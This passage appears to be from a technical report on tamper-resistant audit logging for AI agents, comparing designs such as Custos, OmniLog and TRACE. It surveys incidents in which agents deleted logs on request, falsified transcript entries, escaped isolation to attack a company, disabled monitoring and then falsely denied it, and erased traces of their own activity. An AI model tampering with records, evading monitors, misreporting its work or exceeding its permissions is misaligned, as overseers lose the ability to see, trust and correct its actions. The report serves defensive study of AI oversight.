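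The entries stay on the host's ordinary disk, so without its audits Custos could detect deletion but not prevent it. Paccagnella and colleagues regarded a central log server as a single point of failure, because an intruder could answer the server's requests honestly while trying to break into it. Custos instead has the hosts audit each other. At regular intervals, every host picks some others at random, asks for their recent entries, checks the signatures and keeps a copy. Each block of entries ends up on a set number of machines.

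Suppose the last audit in the running example came at entry 1,200. Other hosts have entries 1 to 1,200, including the email. The agent can destroy the 30 entries written since then, but the next audit will reveal the loss. Killing the logger doesn't help the agent, because the enclave checks its saved state against a hardware counter when it restarts, and the two won't match after a forced stop.

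To prevent any honest host from getting a copy, the agent would need to control many machines and be lucky. Paccagnella and colleagues consider a network of about 100 hosts, half of them compromised. With four copies of each block, they calculate that the chance that only compromised hosts conduct the audits is just under 6 per cent. With ten copies, it is about 0.06 per cent. These odds would not apply if one password opened every host.

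Custos is built on auditd, so entries wait in the kernel's queue before they reach the enclave. An agent that takes over during that delay can alter them.

OmniLog, the design by Gandhi and colleagues, removes that delay. A small monitor runs at a higher privilege level than the operating system. The kernel passes each log entry to the monitor, which stores it in protected memory before the system call proceeds. A second isolated program later writes the entries to a drive that the operating system can't access. If the machine resets, the monitor saves any entries still in memory. OmniLog logs all system calls, while HardLog covers only 44. It slowed real programs by 3.2 per cent on an Arm computer and 3.6 per cent on an x86 one.

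Zhao and colleagues object that tamper-preventing loggers of this kind need special hardware and cause substantial overhead. But OmniLog relies on features that common processors already have, and its measurements don't support the claim about overhead. Installation may be the bigger obstacle, because on a rented virtual machine the cloud provider controls the level above the operating system, so a customer can't simply put a monitor there.

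Both designs move trust from the kernel to the processor and a smaller program. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* notes that researchers have demonstrated practical attacks on all the main kinds of protected area, because protected areas share parts of the processor with untrusted software. A separate chip avoids this sharing but is slower. An agent that found such an attack could extract Custos's permanent key and sign a new version of the entire log. If Custos instead changed its key over time and erased the old ones, signatures made with the erased keys would still be safe.

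### Remote attestation and TRACE

A verifier somewhere else can't see whether a protected logger is really running. Remote attestation is a way to check:

1. As the processor loads software into the protected area, it computes a hash of that software, called a measurement.
2. The verifier sends a new random number.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the number with a key that its manufacturer vouches for.
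4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with the hash of the software it expected.

The random number stops a captured host from replaying an old answer. A single check soon goes out of date, so MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026) also includes a policy on how often to repeat it.

TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, applies attestation to AI agents. The company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August that it would take over the specification's governance. The foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same package many times, so the figure is a poor measure of how many organisations use TRACE. PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* labels the software a developer preview that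 may still change in incompatible ways.

A TRACE record is a signed file about one agent. The published example lists the processor type, the measurement of the software, a hash of the policy, whether the software was enforcing that policy, the model's name, and a hash of its weights. It also includes the number of tool calls (three), a hash of their transcript, and a link to a public append-only register.

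Valid signatures show the verifier that a genuine processor started a particular program. When that program is a well-examined logger, this is valuable because the operator can't have secretly replaced it with one that omits entries. OPAQUE is right that policies and sandbox settings do not by themselves prove "which controls remained in force" (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*). In the same article, OPAQUE's chief executive goes further and says that TRACE can "prove what they actually did". The record doesn't support that claim, for several reasons.

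The measurement identifies the program but doesn't show that the program is free of flaws. A measurement taken at startup stays the same even if an agent exploits a flaw an hour later.

The recorder also needs a protected area separate from the agent's. Poireault explains that the AMD technology used by TRACE encrypts a virtual machine's memory, which keeps out the cloud company's administrators and the software that runs the virtual machines. The encryption does not keep out an agent whose tools run inside that virtual machine. If the agent takes over the machine, it can use any signing key it finds in memory, and the startup measurement will still be correct.

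The transcript hash reveals changes to the transcript but doesn't preserve its contents. If the agent destroys the only copy of entry 300, the TRACE record contains neither the recipient nor the file. The count includes only calls that passed through the recorder, so it misses an email sent by another route. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the processor on the agent's host can't measure the weights, so their hash depends on the developer's word.

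The record also doesn't show that anyone permitted a particular action. Zhao proposes a test that would suit TRACE. The tester plants known violations in a full set of records, deletes some of the records, signs the shortened log again, and sees whether a checker still reaches the right verdict or at least returns "undecidable". Zhao hasn't run this test.

### What each design preserves

The table covers the case where the agent gained its new rights on the logging host, and anything in the last column is in addition to those rights. None of the designs can recover an entry that never reached the store.

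| Design | Agent can write to the log file | Agent has administrator rights or kernel control | Agent also controls the outside store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-secure tags alone | Changes are detectable, but contents may be lost | The same for entries tagged before the takeover | No outside store; the verifier's secret must stay safe |
| Remote collector | Every entry that arrived | Every entry that arrived before the takeover | Nothing |
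| Cloud storage with a retention lock | Every entry that arrived | Every entry that arrived before the takeover | Locked entries, unless the agent can lift the lock |
| HardLog | All logged entries | All but the last 15 milliseconds at most | Nothing, if the agent has the administrator's key |
| OmniLog | All logged entries | All entries from before the takeover | Nothing certain, once the monitor fails |
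| Custos | Copies from past audits; later changes are detectable | The same, except entries altered in the kernel's queue | Copies on hosts the agent doesn't control |

For an agent with a good network connection, a collector that confirms each harness entry before the tool runs offers the most protection for the least work. A retention lock on the collector's storage guards against a stolen password. HardLog and OmniLog work better for the dense kernel record of an exploit, or for machines that are often offline.

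Forward integrity is still useful when a remote copy exists, because it protects entries that wait on the host during an outage and stops the agent from exploiting the outage afterwards. Suppose the network failed from entry 290 to entry 310. When it comes back, 21 entries are expected to reach the collector late, and their timestamps can't show whether the host wrote them at the time or the agent invented them after the takeover. The tags can, because only someone with A(300), for example, can make a valid tag for position 300.

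Tags also reduce how much the verifier has to trust the collector. If the agent or a dishonest administrator rewrites the remote copy, the altered entries no longer match their tags. For this to work, the operator must keep A(0) off the collector, even though storing it there would let the collector check entries as they arrive.

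## Observations of deployed agents, incidents and record-keeping rules

A remote collector or write-once store protects an agent's records only if someone has set it up. In a May 2026 paper comparing agents with operating systems, Pirch and colleagues report that most agents keep a simple log file in JSON, a common text format, and that malicious tools or add-on skills can overwrite it. They don't say how many agents "most" covers, but the paper includes tests of four.

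### Four agents asked to delete their logs

The researchers sorted open-source agents into four groups and took the most popular project on GitHub from each. OpenClaw is a general-purpose assistant, IronClaw is a version built for security, and Nanobot is designed to have little code. NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox, which restricts what the agent can reach. The study excluded hosted coding assistants because their makers control them more tightly, so the results may not apply to them.

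Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, which the researchers reset to the same saved state before every test. A monitor in the kernel recorded what the agent actually did. In one test, they told the agent a secret, which ended up in its session log, and then asked it to delete the log's contents. In another, they asked it to delete its security audit log. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

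| Agent | Deleted the session log's contents | Deleted the audit log |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Yes | Yes |
| IronClaw | Yes | Not applicable |
| Nanobot | No | Not applicable |
| NemoClaw | Yes | Yes |

NemoClaw's sandbox stopped the agent from changing its own code and configuration, but not from emptying its log, presumably because the log was inside the sandbox. A sandbox protects the rest of the machine from the agent, so an operator who wants to protect the log has to keep it outside the sandbox.

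The choice of language model made little difference. The main tests used an open-weight Qwen model. When the researchers repeated them on OpenClaw and IronClaw with two Gemini models and GPT-5.5, the agent deleted its session log in five of the six combinations.

These agents deleted their logs because somebody asked them to, so the tests don't measure how often an agent would do so unprompted. The attacker needed only a messaging account that the agent would answer, and never gained administrator rights. The researchers mostly used default settings and told the developers what they had found, so later versions may behave differently.

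Forward-secure tags would have exposed the deletions only if the logger ran under a separate account, where the agent couldn't read the key. With that separation, ordinary file permissions would already have blocked this attack. The tags would matter if the agent later gained administrator rights.

### Altered transcripts in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board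 and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They had found how to get the right answers by cheating, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the investigators' dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7 per cent succeeded in falsifying some entries as they were being written. Those entries showed a different command from the one the agent had run, or a different result from the one it had received.

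All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. More careful falsification would have been harder to spot, and the investigators can't rule out that they missed some.

Forward integrity wouldn't have prevented this, because the entries were already false when the system recorded them. The agents had replaced part of the software that carried out their tool calls, so the missing protection was separation. A recorder beyond their reach could have logged which program actually ran.

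But the agents could falsify only what came next in the transcript, so the several steps they took to prepare the deception stayed visible. Some agents tried to remove this evidence and found log files inside their containers, the isolated environments they ran in. They could edit or delete these files, but several correctly concluded that the authoritative copy was somewhere else. Some deleted the files anyway, in case it helped. Wijk and colleagues found no case of an agent changing the earlier part of its real transcript, though again they can't rule it out.

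An outside copy therefore seems to have served the purpose that forward integrity would serve on a machine without one. But resetting a container could wipe the most recent activity from the transcript, and some agents deliberately tried to cause a reset. The investigators saw no sign that this worked during the period they studied. This tactic resembles the attack that Avizheh and colleagues analysed, in which an insider passes off a deletion as a crash. Storing each entry outside the container before carrying out the tool call would prevent a reset from destroying anything important.

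### Checking the transcripts for gaps

Ordinary faults had damaged the records too. Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because of container resets, and an unknown share seemed to stop too early. Numbered entries and a closing entry would have shown directly which transcripts were incomplete. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators had to reconstruct approximate ones.

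To estimate how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random from a copy of the message board and looked for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Allowing for the gaps within transcripts, the dataset covered a little over 90 per cent of it.

This is the kind of completeness check that a mail gateway makes possible, with the board as the second record. It could reveal missing messages but not other kinds of missing actions. The board was less independent of the agents than a gateway would be, because they could write to the system that stored it and obtained administrator access to that system towards the end of the period. Some agents tried to edit or delete messages. The investigators saw no attempt succeed and think it unlikely that the agents had materially altered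 the copy.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. It made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception by the model but say they might have missed it. Protecting the log doesn't help if the verifier relies on an unreliable summary of it. Using a model from another developer and checking a random sample by hand would reduce this risk.

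### Edits, alerts and accounts that left no entry

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes an earlier version of the model that kept unauthorised edits out of a change history, the list of edits that people or programs have made to a set of files. Anthropic says the model rarely takes misaligned actions, but that its skill makes them very concerning when they happen. Anthropic judged the final version, which it gave only to selected partners for cyber defence, to be its best-aligned model up to then by essentially every available measure.

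The edits were never entered in the change history, so tags on its entries would all have been valid even though the history was incomplete. A verifier could probably have found the missing edits by rebuilding the files from the history and comparing them with the files on disk. A kernel-level record of file writes would have provided a second check, if the agent couldn't switch it off.

In two cases at OpenAI, agents disabled monitoring. On 3 October 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an agent doing repair work turned off automatic alerts to the company's security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the workplace chat, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the second case, which OpenAI discovered three days later, an agent moving a program to a new system removed the program's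 monitoring to make the program match a reference version. The agent then told the user that it had not removed the monitoring.

Forward integrity would have preserved whatever the monitors had already recorded, but neither agent needed to touch those records. Both had permission to change the code or settings that determined what the monitors would report next. Separation would have helped most, for instance a rule that a person must approve an agent's changes to monitoring code before they take effect. A monitor that reports to an outside system every minute would also help, because somebody could notice that the reports had stopped if it were removed. Regular reports wouldn't catch the first case if the monitor kept running and only its alerts were off.

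A forward-secure log would only have preserved the second agent's false denial. Comparing the program before and after the move would have exposed it.

Some traces of an agent's activity are on machines that belong to neither the agent nor its operator. The cybersecurity firm Asymmetric Security examined the activity of OpenAI agents that targeted Australian government websites and other public bodies between March and September 2026. Its 1 October report says the agents tried to erase traces of what they had done, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026). The agents opened private accounts with a web analytics provider, and these accounts hid what they were searching for. They also set up throwaway email addresses, including one whose inbox would delete itself after 48 hours.

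Asymmetric could not determine whether the cover-up was deliberate. The work had begun with innocent tasks such as collecting health statistics. An agent might choose a temporary inbox either to hide or because it is a quick way to register on a website.

A protected log on the agent's host would have kept the commands that created the accounts, if the harness recorded them, but not messages that existed only in someone else's inbox. To preserve those messages, the operator needs either a gateway that copies traffic as it passes or the outside service's cooperation before the 48 hours end.

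### Motive and frequency

The best evidence about motive comes from the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI had kept the agents' written reasoning. In every case the investigators saw, the agents wrote that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. They showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read it too. If OpenAI had followed Bindschaedler and colleagues' advice to leave reasoning out of the log, this evidence would not exist. A model's written reasoning may not be what causes its behaviour, and an agent that expected people to read its reasoning might write something else.

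In the two monitoring cases, the agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI suggests this may be harmless persistence taken too far, but has said publicly that it has no "satisfying explanation" yet. Persistence explains the removal better than it explains the false denial.

An operator can decide how to store logs without knowing an agent's motive, since an entry deleted by mistake is as hard to recover as one deleted on purpose. Motive matters more for predicting what an agent will try next. An agent that wants to fool a scorer has no reason to attack a copy the scorer never reads, whereas an agent hiding from its operator would look for every copy.

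None of these cases gives a rate for ordinary use. The 7 per cent figure describes transcripts that OpenAI had selected mainly because the agents used the message board. The tests launched tens of thousands of agents. If the total was 20,000, and falsification occurred only in the 96 transcripts with clear evidence of it, the share would be about half a per cent. Even that share would come from an unusual setting, because an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible to solve as intended and OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

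Published incidents are also limited to those somebody detected. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models had sometimes tried to alter or erase their activity logs during internal tests, but had never succeeded. A successful attempt might have left no evidence of itself. Tampering that is rare per run can also be frequent at a company that does many runs. If, hypothetically, one run in 100,000 involved tampering, a developer with a million runs a day would have ten cases daily.

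The incidents show that agents sometimes interfere with records or monitoring without being asked to. They are weaker evidence that key evolution is needed, because none involved an agent that took over a logging host and then rewrote older entries unnoticed. Given the failures that occurred, separate loggers, second records and outside copies should come first.

### What the EU and US rules require

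Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets a similar minimum for the organisations that use these systems.

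The Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its purpose, such as hiring, credit scoring or running critical infrastructure. An agent that sorts office email would usually fall outside these articles, but the same software could fall under them if it were used to rank job applicants.

Neither Article 12 nor Article 19 mentions tamper evidence, key evolution or separate storage. A JSON file that the agent can overwrite could meet Article 12's requirement to record events. If the agent deleted the file within six months, the provider might be in breach of Article 19. This gives the provider a reason to protect the file, but Article 19 doesn't specify a method. Article 15 requires resistance to attacks by unauthorised third parties, a term that doesn't obviously cover the AI system itself.

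The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for the listed high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. Providers should check the current consolidated text before relying on the original date.

In the United States, the call by NIST's cybersecurity centre comes closer to the problem, because it names the agent as a possible source of tampering. The call is not binding, and it describes a result that an operator could reach with a remote collector, a write-once store or evolving keys. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives a reason to want that result: people should be able to trace each consequential action to a human and contest it afterwards. A customer who disputes entry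 300 can't contest it effectively if the agent has replaced it. The paper's review of 89 sources found few documented deployments that reliably allow such tracing and contesting while also keeping the agent within the authority it was given.

NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue is more specific. Its control on protecting audit information has enhancements that call for write-once media, storage on a physically separate system, and cryptographic protection of the records. None of them requires key evolution, so an organisation could meet the cryptographic enhancement with a permanent signing key on the host. The enhancement on separate storage lets each organisation decide how often to copy its records. If the operator in the running example chose once a day, the agent would control the host and every entry hours before the first copy left the machine.
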